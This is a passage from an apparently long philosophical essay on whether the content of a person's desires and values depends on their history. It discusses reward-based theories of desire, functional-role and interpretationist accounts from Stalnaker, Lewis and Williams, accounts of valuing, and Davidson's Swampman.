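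Whyte recognised that his two conditions can't cover a desire to be cremated, and they can't cover the novelist's wish either. For such desires he adds the principle that a desire is for whatever is sure to result from any action it causes, if the beliefs behind the action are true. The novelist gives her papers to a library because she believes its readers will remember her, and she pays for a prize because she believes its winners will. If these beliefs are true, both actions lead to her being remembered. The beliefs, in turn, get their truth conditions from the desires they help to fulfil, beginning with simple ones like the desire for chocolate.

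Chandler argues that this procedure fails. Whyte defines a belief's truth condition as what would be enough to fulfil *any* desire the belief might combine with. The belief about the library's readers combines with the wish to be remembered, so we would need to know what the wish is for before we could work out what the belief is about. Whyte could give up the step-by-step order and solve for all the contents together, as Papineau does with his simultaneous equations. What the novelist wishes for would then depend on a network of her present beliefs and desires, and reinforcement would fix the contents of only a few of them. Chandler also doubts the further principle, since true beliefs can guarantee more than an agent cares about. Every plan that succeeds in getting the novelist remembered, for instance, also has the result that somebody outlives her, but that isn't what she wants.

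### Dretske's rat

Fred Dretske's account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), which Chandler calls similar to Whyte's, gives past rewards a specific role. Dretske holds that a desire is for the outcome whose power to reinforce behaviour depends on that desire. For example, a rat that has not eaten since yesterday leans by chance on a lever in its cage and gets a food pellet. After this has happened several times, the rat presses the lever regularly. A well-fed rat may also lean on the lever and get pellets, but they do little to make it press again. Pellets reinforce pressing only when the animal is in a certain internal state, and this makes the state a desire for food. In a thirsty rat, a different state gives water the power to reinforce behaviour.

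Much of this story concerns the past. Earlier pellets explain why hunger now leads the rat to press the lever rather than, say, turn in circles. Dretske calls them a *structuring cause* because they set up the connection between hunger and pressing. He contrasts this with the *triggering cause* of a particular press, such as the sight of the lever. The past also affects how the rat represents its cage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske thinks that a representation's content is what it has the function of indicating, and that conditioning can give it that function. A state that came to control pressing because it indicated the lever would acquire the function of indicating the lever.

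However, earlier pellets do not make the rat's hunger a desire for food. The first pellet could strengthen pressing only because the rat was already in a state in which food reinforces behaviour. Natural selection no doubt explains why rats have such a state, but Dretske's definition of desire does not mention selection.

Suppose a surgeon rewires an untrained rat so that it matches the trained one. Past pellets don't explain why this rat presses the lever, and on Dretske's account its perceptual states may lack the functions that training gave the other rat's states. But its hunger is still for food, because food would reinforce what it does.

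Dretske can explain many human desires by deriving them from simpler ones through beliefs. People want money, for example, because of what they think it will buy. The novelist's wish for fame after her death doesn't fit this pattern, because that fame will never reinforce anything she does and is not a means to anything that will. Praise does reinforce her writing, and may well be how she came to have the wish. A defender of Dretske could say that she really wants praise, or the comfort of expecting to be remembered. But her friend's lie would give her that comfort without fulfilling her wish.

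### Treating something as a reward

Tim Schroeder, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), ties desire to what an agent represents. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, the three faces are motivation, pleasure and reward. Schroeder makes reward the essential one. One reason not to choose motivation is Warren Quinn's case of a man who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from doing so and can give no reason for it. He is disposed to turn radios on but doesn't seem to want them on.

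Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes the theory as Schroeder later developed it with Nomy Arpaly. To desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a particular kind of learning. The system responsible for this learning stores values for kinds of things and uses them to predict how much reward is coming. It also computes how much reward is arriving, and the difference produces a learning signal:

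*learning signal = reward received − reward expected*

If a rat expects 2 units of reward from the lever and gets 5, the signal is +3 and the stored value rises. Once the rat expects 5 and gets 5, the signal is 0 and the rat learns nothing more, though the pellet is still a reward. If the lever then jams and delivers nothing, the signal is −5 and the value falls.

The reward need not be food. Arpaly and Schroeder describe Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back as his partner approaches and sees his partner smile. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, then either the smile or what it signified was a reward for him. He plausibly wanted his partner's approval for its own sake, and the smile as an instance of that approval.

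Schroeder's definition does not require any such episode to have taken place. People have desires while they are asleep or under anaesthetic. He writes that to desire something is "to be so organized that" representations of it would contribute to reward signals if they occurred. Pober compares a desire to a light bulb that is connected to a switch, whether or not anyone has ever pressed it. So the woman who acquired a taste for chocolate over thirty years and the woman who got hers from a surgeon last night both want chocolate if their brains now link representations of chocolate to reward in the same way.

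This verdict assumes that both women can represent chocolate. Schroeder's definition refers to representations of the desired thing, so it presupposes states that are already about something. It explains what makes a woman want chocolate rather than merely think about it, but not what makes her thoughts about chocolate in the first place. A historical theorist could accept everything Schroeder says about reward and still hold that the surgeon's patient can't represent chocolate without the right kind of past. The dependence claim would then be true of her desire because it was true of her representations.

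Given such representations, the theory handles several of the earlier cases well. The brain responds to what the agent represents, accurately or not, but whether a desire is fulfilled depends on the facts. Imitation cherries may produce a reward signal because the woman takes them for real ones, but she still desires real cherries. The novelist would get a reward signal from her friend's lie, just as she would from a true report, but the lie does not fulfil her wish because she represents being remembered. On this account, she can want posthumous fame even though she will never experience it.

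A capacity for this kind of learning may not be enough for desire. Pober mentions a version of Quinn's man whose reward system gives the right signals when he turns on radios, but who is otherwise unchanged. Schroeder's definition implies that he wants the radios on, but anyone who doubted that the original man wanted this may doubt it here too. The capacity may not be necessary either. If an injury destroyed a father's ability to learn from reward, but he still planned visits to his daughter and missed her when she was away, it would be hard to deny that he wanted to see her. Schroeder could reply that no real injury would have only this effect, because the same brain systems contribute to action and feeling. That would make the case unlikely, but it would not show that learning is what makes the father's state a desire.

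A reviewer of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions Schroeder's move from reward to desire. The reviewer suggests that rewards, in the ordinary sense, are things people deserve or have consciously worked for, and that they change later behaviour through conscious expectations. A theory of reinforcement might therefore reveal nothing about reward in this sense, or about desire. Arpaly and Schroeder can avoid this problem by first taking desires to be whatever causes the actions, feelings and thoughts that people associate with desire, and then using neuroscience to find out what that is.

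### The dopamine evidence

Schroeder locates the human reward system in a circuit that includes the ventral tegmental area, the substantia nigra and the basal ganglia, and sends signals to regions that initiate movement. Much of the evidence concerns cells that release dopamine. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded these cells in monkeys and found the pattern that the learning signal should have. The cells fired when juice arrived unexpectedly, stopped responding to it once a cue predicted it, and fired below their usual rate when predicted juice failed to arrive.

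Pober cites later work by Kent Berridge (2012) and Jeong and colleagues (2022) as raising doubts about whether this circuit computes reward. Berridge argues that dopamine makes things attractive, so an animal can come to want something more without liking it more. Jeong and colleagues argue from recordings in mice that dopamine helps animals learn which events cause which. Pober thinks the more general idea, that brains process and predict reward values, is still safe. The theory could therefore survive if a different circuit turned out to compute reward. But if Berridge is right, the state that moves people to act may not be the one that treats an outcome as a reward, in which case Arpaly and Schroeder's own method would support a different theory of desire.

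Pober's revision identifies desire with the reward that the system expects, whereas Arpaly and Schroeder identify it with what the system treats as a reward when it arrives. He imagines Marge, who finds the thought of frog legs disgusting, tries them to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she wanted frog legs all along, because her brain was ready to treat the taste as a reward. On Pober's theory, she wants them only once she expects them to be rewarding, which is closer to what most people would say. The two theories also describe addiction differently. On Pober's reading of the evidence, an addict's brain predicts more reward from the drug than it delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder regard this as a faulty prediction, not a desire, which is why they think addiction can reduce responsibility. For Pober, desires are states of the part of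 the system that makes predictions.

An agent's expectations come from past experience, but for Pober her present expectations make up her desires, so his revision doesn't bring back the dependence claim. But it does make the novelist's wish harder to explain. The system stores values for kinds of things the agent has encountered, and the novelist has never encountered fame after her death. Her brain may extend its predictions from praise she has heard to praise she won't hear, but she knows she won't be there to receive any reward.

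Researchers also disagree about what can be rewarding. De Font Reaulx describes a nativist view, common in neuroscience, on which some stimuli, such as high-calorie food, innately trigger reward signals, and other things acquire value by predicting those stimuli. Love and science would then be worth pursuing only as means to more reward signals. A rival view holds that achieving goals a person has acquired, such as truth or her children's well-being, is itself rewarding. Schroeder needs something like the rival view for his theory to cover a father's care for his daughter or the novelist's wish.

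### Reward signals as evidence

Another possibility is that Marge had always valued the taste of frog legs and found this out by eating them. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell defend a general view of this kind, on which reward signals are evidence about a person's values. The values are not about the signals, just as a weather forecast is not about the barometer. A brain forms beliefs about what it values and revises them as signals come in, much as it revises its other beliefs.

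Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a computer-generated video of a strange object to explain what the signals are evidence of. The object doesn't exist, but a viewer can recognise it from scene to scene and notice a scratch she had missed, because the most compact description of the images treats them as views of one thing. Similarly, a person has values to the extent that one can describe many of her reward signals compactly as the products of a consistent valuation. Wentworth and Lorell accept that people's reward signals might turn out not to fit such a description.

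They use the idea to separate changes in values from changes in beliefs about values. If a woman's reward signals change lastingly when she has a child, two valuations may fit the record better than one, in which case her values have changed. A man who thinks he wants power may discover that he can't bear to step on others to get it. If he would have felt this way all along, a single valuation fits throughout, and he has learned something about himself. A drug rush need not count as either kind of change, because the user knows that drugs interfere with reward signals, just as a viewer knows that a half-blue screen means a faulty television. But one commenter on the post replied that some people regard the rush as something they really want. The commenter thought that whether someone blames the drug depends on how they feel about the idea of themselves pursuing the rush. If so, knowing how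 drugs work is not enough to decide which signals to discount.

Another commenter thought that the proposal still tied values too closely to reward, and gave the example of rats that find salt unpleasant until they are short of it. It seems better to say that the rats valued a stable internal balance throughout than that their values changed. Someone replied, accepting this provided that the single value describes the signals more compactly.

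How well a description fits depends on which signals it has to cover. If it covers only signals a person has actually received, the surgeon's patient has a different record of signals from the woman who has enjoyed chocolate for thirty years, and their values may differ because of their pasts, as the dependence claim allows. If it also covers signals their brains would produce, the two women may well have the same values. Wentworth and Lorell's examples support both readings, since the new mother's signals are actual, while the case of the man who wanted power depends partly on what he would have felt.

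The novelist has never received a reward signal from being remembered after her death, but she has received many from praise and from thoughts about the future. These signals fit a valuation on which she cares about being remembered, but they also fit one on which she cares only about believing that she will be. Her reaction to the deathbed lie could help decide between the two. If it pains her to imagine dying happy while her manuscripts are thrown away, that is evidence that she cares about being remembered. But she can react this way only if she can already distinguish being remembered from being told that she will be.

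## The constitutive view: content, present role and relations to other attitudes

On the constitutive view, facts about what the novelist is like now make her wish a wish to be remembered. She can distinguish being remembered from being told that she will be. She makes plans that would get her remembered, drops them if she learns that they won't work, and hates the thought of a comforting lie. Her past explains how she became this way, but she would still want to be remembered if she had become this way by a different route.

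There is good reason to expect the content of a person's values to depend on the present. People talk about her values to understand what she will do, what would disappoint her and how she would choose in a new situation, and all of this depends on how she is now. A historical theorist could answer that a shopkeeper's treatment of a ten-pound note also depends on how the note looks now, yet a perfect forgery is still a forgery because of who printed it. Even if the present matters for most purposes, a constitutive theorist still has to show that present facts can pick out one object for a value and exclude the others.

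### Functional role

A state's functional role is the pattern of causes and effects it has within an agent's present psychology. Robert Stalnaker used this idea to define desire in *Inquiry* (1984). On his account, to desire that P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe that P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. Van Rooy, in *Some analyses of pro-attitudes*, calls this the pragmatic or functional conception of attitudes and points out that it is compatible with several analyses of desire.

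Suppose the novelist gives her papers to a library because she believes it will keep them and scholars will read them. If she is right, the gift will tend to get her remembered. If the library throws the papers away, the gift will fail, but she still wanted to be remembered, because the formula concerns what her actions would bring about if her beliefs were true. The formula applies whether or not anything has ever rewarded her for such actions, and it would apply even if she had formed the wish this morning.

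As it stands, the formula covers too much. If the novelist's beliefs are true, her papers will also fill two metres of shelving. She knows this, but she doesn't want to fill shelves. Chandler raised the same difficulty for Whyte's very similar principle. An obvious repair is to ask what she would do if her beliefs changed. She would still give the papers if she learned that the library would scan them and use no shelves, but she would look for another library if she learned that nobody would ever open them. The repair also works for Chandler's kind of example, in which somebody has to outlive the novelist if she is to be remembered. She is already sure that people will outlive her whatever she does, so wanting that would give her no reason to part with her papers.

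Even with this repair, the formula doesn't solve Papineau's equation with two unknowns. If someone tells the woman that the taps have changed places, she turns the right one instead of the left. But this also fits the swapped description, on which she is trying to get coffee from the tap she thinks gives coffee.

A functionalist can add that a state's role includes its causes. A cup of tea in front of the woman tends to make her believe there is tea in the cup. On the swapped description, she believes there is coffee in it, and she is wrong almost every time she looks. This is a strong reason to reject the swap, and it doesn't depend on natural selection or past learning. But it raises the same problem as the case of Joan, who took a small fox for a cat. Weak coffee in bad light might also make the woman believe there is tea in the cup, so the functionalist still has to explain why only some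 causes of her belief determine what it is about.

### Interpreting beliefs and desires together

Interpretationists choose among the possible contents by asking which of them make the best sense of the agent as a whole. On their view, an agent has the beliefs and desires that the best overall interpretation assigns to her. The approach draws on decision theory, in which a rational agent weighs how much she wants each outcome by how probable she thinks it is. Suppose that carrying an umbrella costs a woman one unit of bother, and that getting wet would cost her *w* units. If she thinks the probability of rain is *p*, she should carry the umbrella when

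*p × w > 1*.

Seeing her carry it doesn't reveal either number. The product is 2 whether she thinks rain has a probability of 0.5 and minds getting wet a little (*w* = 4), or thinks it has a probability of 0.1 and minds a great deal (*w* = 20).

In the 1920s Frank Ramsey found a way to separate the two quantities. Suppose a woman prefers chocolate to tea, and we offer her two bets on a coin. One pays chocolate for heads and tea for tails, and the other pays the reverse. If she doesn't mind which bet she gets, she must think heads and tails equally likely, or she would choose the bet that pays chocolate on the likelier side. Once we have an event she thinks has an even chance, we can use her choices among further bets to measure how much she wants other things, and then how probable she thinks other events are.

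This method measures how strong beliefs and desires are, given what they are about, so it does not solve the problem of two unknowns. Chalmers observes in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism* that Ramsey took certain preferences for granted. We had to know that the woman regarded the prizes as chocolate and tea. If we swap chocolate and tea throughout the description, all the measurements stay the same.

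Donald Davidson extended the idea to language. According to his *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), an interpreter who doesn't understand a speaker cannot begin with detailed knowledge of her beliefs, so he has to work out her beliefs and the meanings of her sentences at the same time. If she utters a certain sentence whenever it rains, it might mean that it is raining or, if she is constantly mistaken about the weather, that it is snowing. Davidson rejects the second interpretation by a principle of charity, under which the interpreter looks for a theory that makes the speaker consistent, mostly right, and in favour of good things by his own standards.

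Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, sets a more general problem. Given all the physical facts about a man called Karl, what are his beliefs and desires, and what do his words mean? Lewis isn't asking how a detective could find out. He wants to know how the physical facts make it the case that Karl has these attitudes and no others. His answer is that everyday platitudes about people implicitly define belief and desire, so that a set of attitudes counts as Karl's if it conforms to those platitudes well enough. He lists six principles. Several are mainly about language, for instance that Karl and the people he talks to generally try to speak truthfully. Two bear directly on what he wants:

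- *Rationalization.* Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what his body does. If his arm goes up, raising it should have at least as much expected value for him as anything else he could have done.
- *Charity.* Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, as far as the other principles allow. Lewis prefers a version that makes allowances for circumstances. Roughly, there should be one way of reasoning that would lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his, and one set of basic values that would yield our desires given our beliefs and his given his.

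The fit need only be approximate, because training can change people's basic values. Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

These principles let Lewis exclude the swapped description of the woman at the taps, because they connect belief to evidence without mentioning desire. Rationalization can't exclude it, since turning the left tap is reasonable on both descriptions. But suppose she has watched tea come out of the left tap many times. Anyone who reasons as we do would conclude that the left tap gives tea. If she concluded that it gives coffee, nothing in her circumstances would explain her reasoning. So she believes that it gives tea, and since she turns it, she wants tea.

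### Natural properties

Other interpretations fit the woman's evidence perfectly. On one, she wants a drink that is tea if someone pours it before 2050 and coffee if someone pours it later. According to Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality* (2004), Lewis dealt with this sort of problem in 1983 by requiring interpretations to use reasonably *natural* properties. Cups of tea resemble one another in a way that cups of tea before 2050 and coffee afterwards do not, so the ordinary interpretation is better.

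Lewis introduced this requirement to answer an argument of Putnam's. If any collection of things, however arbitrary, can be the meaning of a predicate, then every consistent theory is true on some interpretation, and it becomes hard to see how anyone could hold a false theory. Putnam objected in advance that a requirement of naturalness would be just more theory, which needs interpreting like the rest. Lewis replied that an interpretation has to use natural properties whether or not the person being interpreted has any theory about naturalness. Stalnaker finds this reply wholly persuasive.

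Stalnaker is less convinced that the requirement works as Lewis needs it to for belief and desire. It works well for interpreting a language, because we can require each predicate to stand for a natural property. But Lewis wanted to begin with an agent's dispositions to act, which aren't divided into predicates. Stalnaker also thinks that we can make almost any behaviour look rational by adjusting the agent's desires to suit her supposed beliefs, without using any unnatural properties. The original swap is an example, since coffee is no less natural than tea. He would rely instead on how the world causes people's beliefs, which is also what settled the case of the taps.

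Lewis accepted that some attitudes are indeterminate. When no interpretation fits perfectly, several imperfect ones may be equally good, and he suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But he refused to believe that two quite different interpretations of someone's attitudes could both fit perfectly. If anyone proved that the known principles allowed this, he would conclude that we hadn't found all the principles yet. He called this his credo, and it states his confidence without arguing for it. W. V. Quine drew the opposite conclusion. His indeterminacy thesis, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, is that there can never be a single correct way of settling what people mean and believe.

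### History in Lewis's account

Lewis's physical facts about Karl include his past, and the improved principle of charity refers to his "life history of evidence". If two people are now exactly alike but one learned about the taps from tea and the other from coffee, the principle could support attributing different beliefs to them, and so different desires. The 1974 account therefore leaves room for the dependence claim.

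Lewis's revised account, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), gives a person's own history a smaller role. He now thought that an interpretation of Karl should come from a general scheme that assigns attitudes to people on the basis of their total physical state at a moment. The correct scheme is the one that does best for Karl's whole kind, across many individuals and times, including how those individuals might have been. If two people of the same kind are in the same state, the scheme assigns them the same attitudes, even if one learned from tea and the other from coffee. People's histories still help determine which scheme is best for the kind, but Karl's own history has no special role in determining what he wants now.

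Lewis illustrates the change with a mass-produced calculator. In the ordinary model, a certain hardware state stores a certain number in register 17. In one defective calculator, the same state plays an unusual role. Lewis thinks that this calculator still stores the number when it is in that state, because the state does so in calculators of its kind. Similarly, Karl might want fame because he is in the state that is normally the desire for fame in human beings, even if it has odd effects in him.

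Lewis also restricted his account to attitudes in a narrow psychological sense. He uses Saul Kripke's example of Pierre, who has heard of a pretty city called "Londres". Pierre's belief is about London partly because London is the city he heard of, and Lewis does not count that fact as part of Pierre's psychology. This matters for personal attachments. If a father's daughter had an exact double whom he had never met, his present dispositions might fit either girl, but he loves the one he brought up. A constitutive theorist can include his relation to his daughter among the relations to the world that give his love its object. But in this case the relation consists largely of past contact, so the theorist has to include some history in the explanation.

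### Perception first

In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams (2020) uses function to explain what perceptions and intentions represent, and uses interpretation only for the states that lie between them. Williams (2021), a summary of the book, illustrates the appeal to function with a thermostat. A given bend in its metal strip represents a certain range of temperatures because the strip's function in the thermostat is to bend that way at those temperatures. Some sensory states represent things in roughly the same way, and intentions represent the movements they have the function of producing.

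Williams doesn't extend this simple account to belief and desire, because a belief can be false or a desire unsatisfied even when everything in the agent works properly. Harry, for example, doesn't get the world peace he wants because he lacks influence, not because his mind is faulty. Williams instead holds that the correct interpretation of an agent's beliefs and desires is the one that makes her most rational, given what she perceives and does.

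Pautz, reviewing *The Metaphysics of Representation*, imagines that an enemy throws a rock at Sally, an ancestor of ours who lived before language, and she jumps out of the way. We would say that she thinks the rock is coming towards her and doesn't want it to hit her. A perverse interpreter could say that she thinks it is flying away, wants it to hit her, and believes that jumping aside will magically make it turn round. Both interpretations explain the jump, but the ordinary one makes her much more rational. She is in a perceptual state whose function is to respond to approaching things, so she has reason to believe that the rock is approaching, and she also has reason to want to avoid pain.

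Perception alone does not rule out every rival interpretation, because its range is limited. Williams worries that an interpreter could leave Sally's thoughts about things she can perceive unchanged but permute the contents of her thoughts about everything else. Her beliefs would still be consistent, and her actions would still suit her ends. He therefore requires that she also respond well to reasons, for example by expecting unseen places to resemble the ones she has seen. Chalmers thinks this requirement is unnecessary. If Sally can perceive that two things are a metre apart, and can use the same notion of distance in thought, she can think about things two hundred metres away even if she can see only one hundred.

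Chalmers also doubts that responding well to reasons is part of having attitudes. A completely amoral agent is easy to imagine, and one who refuses to learn from experience is not much harder, but an agent who rejects the simplest deductions is very hard to imagine. The point about amoral agents is especially important for values, because if the best interpretation makes people's desires as reasonable as possible, it might seem to give the manipulated woman in Mele's example, who wakes up with a killer's values, better values than she has. Williams can reply that the best interpretation only minimises unreasonable attitudes. If the woman buys a knife, follows her victim home and is furious when he escapes, an interpretation on which she means well would have to give her absurd beliefs. Pautz is right, though, that Williams says much less about reasons for desire than about reasons for belief.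 Pautz suggests that experiences of pleasure and pain might supply some reasons for desire, but that would do little to explain why anyone wants to be remembered after death.

Williams's theory answers the problem of two unknowns better than Stalnaker's formula does, because perception fixes some contents before the interpreter has to consider desire. But it isn't purely constitutive, because it takes its account of perceptual functions from Neander, who explains them by selection. The evidence that makes Sally's desires reasonable therefore has a historical basis. Using Cummins's account of functions instead would avoid this dependence on the past, but it would make misperception harder to explain, for the same reason that Cummins has trouble with diseased hearts.

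Another of Pautz's examples tests whether a state's past role can outweigh its present one. Throughout Sally's life, seeing lions has caused a certain brain state, which has made her run away. Late in her life, a pebble once triggers the state, and she reaches for the pebble. She has no experience of a lion and no inclination to flee. A version of the theory that Williams favours interprets each brain state by its past and present role, and so implies that she briefly believes a lion is there. Pautz finds this incredible, since nothing about her at the time suggests a lion. His verdict is hard to reconcile with Lewis's view of the defective calculator. The calculator example may be persuasive because the users care what the registers are supposed to hold, whereas Sally's belief is supposed to explain her own behaviour.

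### Valuing as more than desiring

A person can want a cigarette every morning without caring about smoking the way she cares about her friends. In *Valuing*, Samuel Scheffler explains the difference by treating valuing as a combination of attitudes. Someone who values a thing believes that it is valuable. She is emotionally vulnerable to how it fares, so she may be anxious when it is in danger and grieve if it is lost, and she regards these emotions as appropriate. She is also disposed to treat considerations about it as reasons for action. The belief alone isn't enough, because one can be sure that birdwatching is worthwhile and not be disappointed to miss a rare heron.

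Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, begins with what people pay attention to. Someone who says something witty to her colleagues has usually been looking for witty things to say, and Edelman thinks this policy of looking reveals more about her than the remark she chooses. Many policies of attention are instrumental, as when a driver watches the road to avoid a crash. Others rest on what Edelman calls a *constitutive judgement*, that one thing is part of another or belongs with it. Someone may decide to be more honest with her friends because honesty seems to her part of a good friendship, and not just a way to get their help. Edelman proposes to call policies of this second kind a person's values.

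Suppose two antique dealers, Ruth and Vera, always tell customers about hidden repairs that lower the price. Ruth does it because she values honesty. Vera does it because she values her reputation and is convinced that every lie is eventually discovered. The two have never acted differently, and they may never do so as long as Vera keeps this conviction. If both are right about their customers, each dealer's actions will bring about both honest dealing and a good reputation, so the simple form of Stalnaker's formula doesn't distinguish what Ruth wants from what Vera wants, but their other attitudes do.

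| Circumstance | Ruth | Vera |
|---|---|---|
| She becomes certain that a customer can't find out about a repair | She mentions it anyway | She sees no reason to mention it |
| She misleads someone by accident, and nobody notices | She is ashamed and tries to correct it | She is relieved |
| A newspaper wrongly calls her a cheat | She is hurt, but she has not failed to be honest | She has lost what she was protecting |
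| She looks back on a sale | She asks whether the customer got a false impression | She asks what the customer will tell other people |

Each row concerns a relation between honesty and something else in the dealer's mind, such as a belief, an emotion or a habit of attention. Together, these relations show that Vera's truthfulness, unlike Ruth's, has a further object. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that an instrumental desire consists partly of the desire for the end and the belief about the means. On this view, Vera's desire to tell the truth consists partly of her desire for a good name. Cox (2020) argues that a common argument for this thesis does not support it. Even if the two desires are separate states, the relation between them still shows why Vera wants to tell the truth.

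Edelman tests such cases by asking whether the agent would be glad to have a clone take over the task, or to automate it. Vera would happily let someone else look after her reputation, but Ruth couldn't satisfy her concern for honesty by having a clone tell the truth while she lied. Edelman reports that his tests almost always agree with one another, though he gives no systematic evidence. The clone test also works badly for values that concern the world more than the agent's own conduct. Someone who cares about a river for its own sake would be glad if a machine kept it clean. Edelman sets aside political causes and visions of how society should be, so his account covers only some of what people value. Scheffler's account also covers the river, since someone who cares about it would grieve if it were poisoned.

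### Which parts of a mind make up a value

If a value consists partly of its relations to other states, it may be hard to say where the value ends. Suppose a woman loves blueberries. She spots them quickly among leaves, picks them without crushing them, and always knows where the nearest bush is. She can't value blueberries without being able to think about them, and she learned what they are by seeing, picking and eating them. On this view, the abilities that connect her with blueberries are part of what makes her attitude one about blueberries, and not merely means of acting on a value that lies deeper.

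It doesn't follow that she would care about something else if she lost a hand. She would learn to pick with the other one, or find blueberries by smell. Something has to connect her with blueberries, but it needn't be any particular organ. One can therefore look for the smallest set of capacities that would keep her aiming at blueberries, and leave out whatever she would easily relearn. If she forgot where the bushes were, for example, she would go and look for them, so that knowledge isn't part of the value. The boundary will be blurred, but that isn't a problem for a constitutive theorist, since people know what makes something a table even though there is no exact point at which a pile of wood becomes one.

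### Constitutivism about norms

In ethics, "constitutivism" usually means a different doctrine, about where norms get their authority. Christine Korsgaard argues that to act at all, a person must unify herself as an agent, which she can do only by following certain principles. David Velleman argues that action aims at making sense to the agent, and derives reasons for acting from that aim. Judith Jarvis Thomson held a related view about goodness. On her view, what a toaster is settles what a good toaster is, so a toaster that always burns the bread is bad by the standards of its kind.

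None of these views explains what a particular value is about. If Korsgaard is right, Vera may be required to be honest even when no one could catch her, but that wouldn't turn her concern for her reputation into a concern for honesty. Someone could also accept Scheffler's description of valuing and think that agency imposes no norms. Interpretationism does connect the two subjects, because Lewis and Williams use standards of rationality to determine what an agent believes and desires. But they don't use those standards to prove to her that she should be rational.

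Another debate concerns whether things are good because people favour them. Garcia and Green Werkmäster (2018), in *Subjectivism and the Framework of Constitutive Grounds*, discuss the view that attitudes are the "constitutive grounds" of value, somewhat as the conventions of chess make a move legal. On that view, knowledge is good because we favour it. This presupposes that our favouring is already about knowledge, and a theory of content has to explain why it is.

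### Does every change of belief change a value?

If a value gets its content from its relations to an agent's other attitudes, changing any of those attitudes may seem to change the value. A father who learns that his daughter has moved to another office would no longer care about quite the same thing. Two people could hardly ever share a value, because no two people have all the same beliefs.

Stalnaker agrees that this would be disastrous, but he distinguishes it from other claims that people call holism. One can hold that an interpreter must consider all of someone's attitudes together and still think that small changes in them have small effects. He gives the example of a map of Melbourne on which someone has switched two neighbouring suburbs, Collingwood and Fitzroy. No separate piece of the map represents just the fact that one suburb lies east of the other, but most of what the map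 represents stays the same after the switch. The father's love is plausibly similar. Both before and after he learned about the office, the best interpretation of him is that he cares about his daughter.

On Stalnaker's reading, however, Lewis's theory of language does have the bad consequence. According to that theory, a name or predicate applies to whatever best fits everything the speaker accepts. If the speaker changes his mind about anything, the description behind each of his words changes a little, and strictly speaking nearly all his sentences express something new. Lewis could reply that the father's words still refer to the same woman. Stalnaker thinks that if shared reference explains communication, there is little point in insisting on the unstable descriptions.

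Chalmers distinguishes the view that a state's content is its role in reasoning from the view that its role only makes it have that content. On the second view, different roles can produce the same content, so the father's beliefs about his daughter may change every day and still be about her. Other theorists limit the relevant role to certain key inferences. They then have to explain why those inferences are the important ones, and it is doubtful that anyone has a general answer. For Ruth, the connection between honesty and not misleading people seems essential, while its connection with antiques doesn't, but it is much less clear whether honesty requires volunteering information.

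### Whether a value can change

People's values change, and a constitutive theorist seems to have difficulty saying how. Suppose at twenty Ruth thinks honesty means never saying anything false. By forty she also tries not to leave a false impression, and she feels guilty about silences that wouldn't have troubled her before. If her value consists in its relations to her other attitudes, and many of these have changed, she may seem to have lost one value and acquired another.

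Critics raise a similar objection to Thomson's theory of goodness. People now expect a good airliner to do little damage to the climate, which nobody expected in the 1930s. If the standards for a good airliner follow from what an airliner is, then new standards seem to mean a new kind of thing, not a change in the standards for the same kind. This objection depends on Thomson's claim that a kind fixes its own standards, and accounts of valuing include no such claim about attitudes. Scheffler, for example, can allow a person's emotions and her sense of what counts as a reason to shift over the years.

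Separating a value from its content helps with Ruth's case. Nearly all the effects of the father's love have changed since his daughter was four, when it made him tie her shoes, but its object has stayed the same. The object of Ruth's value has probably shifted, from avoiding false statements to avoiding false impressions. We can still say that she has one value whose content has changed, because the later attitude grew out of the earlier one by many small steps, most of which she would call learning what honesty involves. If she had suddenly lost the first attitude at thirty and later acquired the second from a new circle of friends, it would be more natural to count two values.

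This answer uses history only to settle whether an earlier value and a later one are the same value. What Ruth cares about at forty can still depend on how she is at forty. A value that formed a minute ago could then already have a definite object, even though it grew out of no earlier value.

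## An agent with no past: does a duplicate formed by chance want anything?

In Donald Davidson's 1987 story of Swampman, all of an agent's apparent values formed a moment ago. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into his exact physical replica, made of different molecules. The replica leaves the swamp just as Davidson would have. He seems to recognise Davidson's friends and to return their greetings in English. He moves into Davidson's house and appears to write philosophy articles there, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

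On the view that content depends only on present organisation, Swampman should want nearly everything Davidson wanted. Davidson disagreed. He held that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and can't remember Davidson's house. Nor can Swampman mean *house* by the sound he makes, since he did not learn it in a context that would give it that meaning, or any other. Davidson couldn't see how Swampman could have any thoughts at all. But he allowed that a creature formed by accident could come to think, given time to build up a causal history with the things around it.

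Davidson's reasons support the claim that Swampman can't remember better than the claim that he can't want. Nobody can remember a house he has never seen, just as nobody can be a veteran of a war he wasn't in. Wanting doesn't obviously work like that, since people want things they have never had. If Swampman is standing in cold water near a dry bank, it is much less clear that he can't want to be dry than that he can't remember the house.

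The answer may depend on which desire we consider. Swampman might have no desires, or he might have general ones, such as a desire for water, but be unable to care about any particular person. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, admits that it would seem odd to deny that his own duplicate could represent the wetness of the water or the attractions of the bank. He is more doubtful that the duplicate could represent Papineau's wife Rose, or Nelson's Column, because it has had no causal contact with either.

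Strictly, the dependence claim applies to agents whose values are about different things, so it doesn't cover Swampman, who on Davidson's view has no values yet. But a theory that denies him all content because of his past makes content depend on the past at least as much as the dependence claim does.

### Whether Swampman wants anything at all

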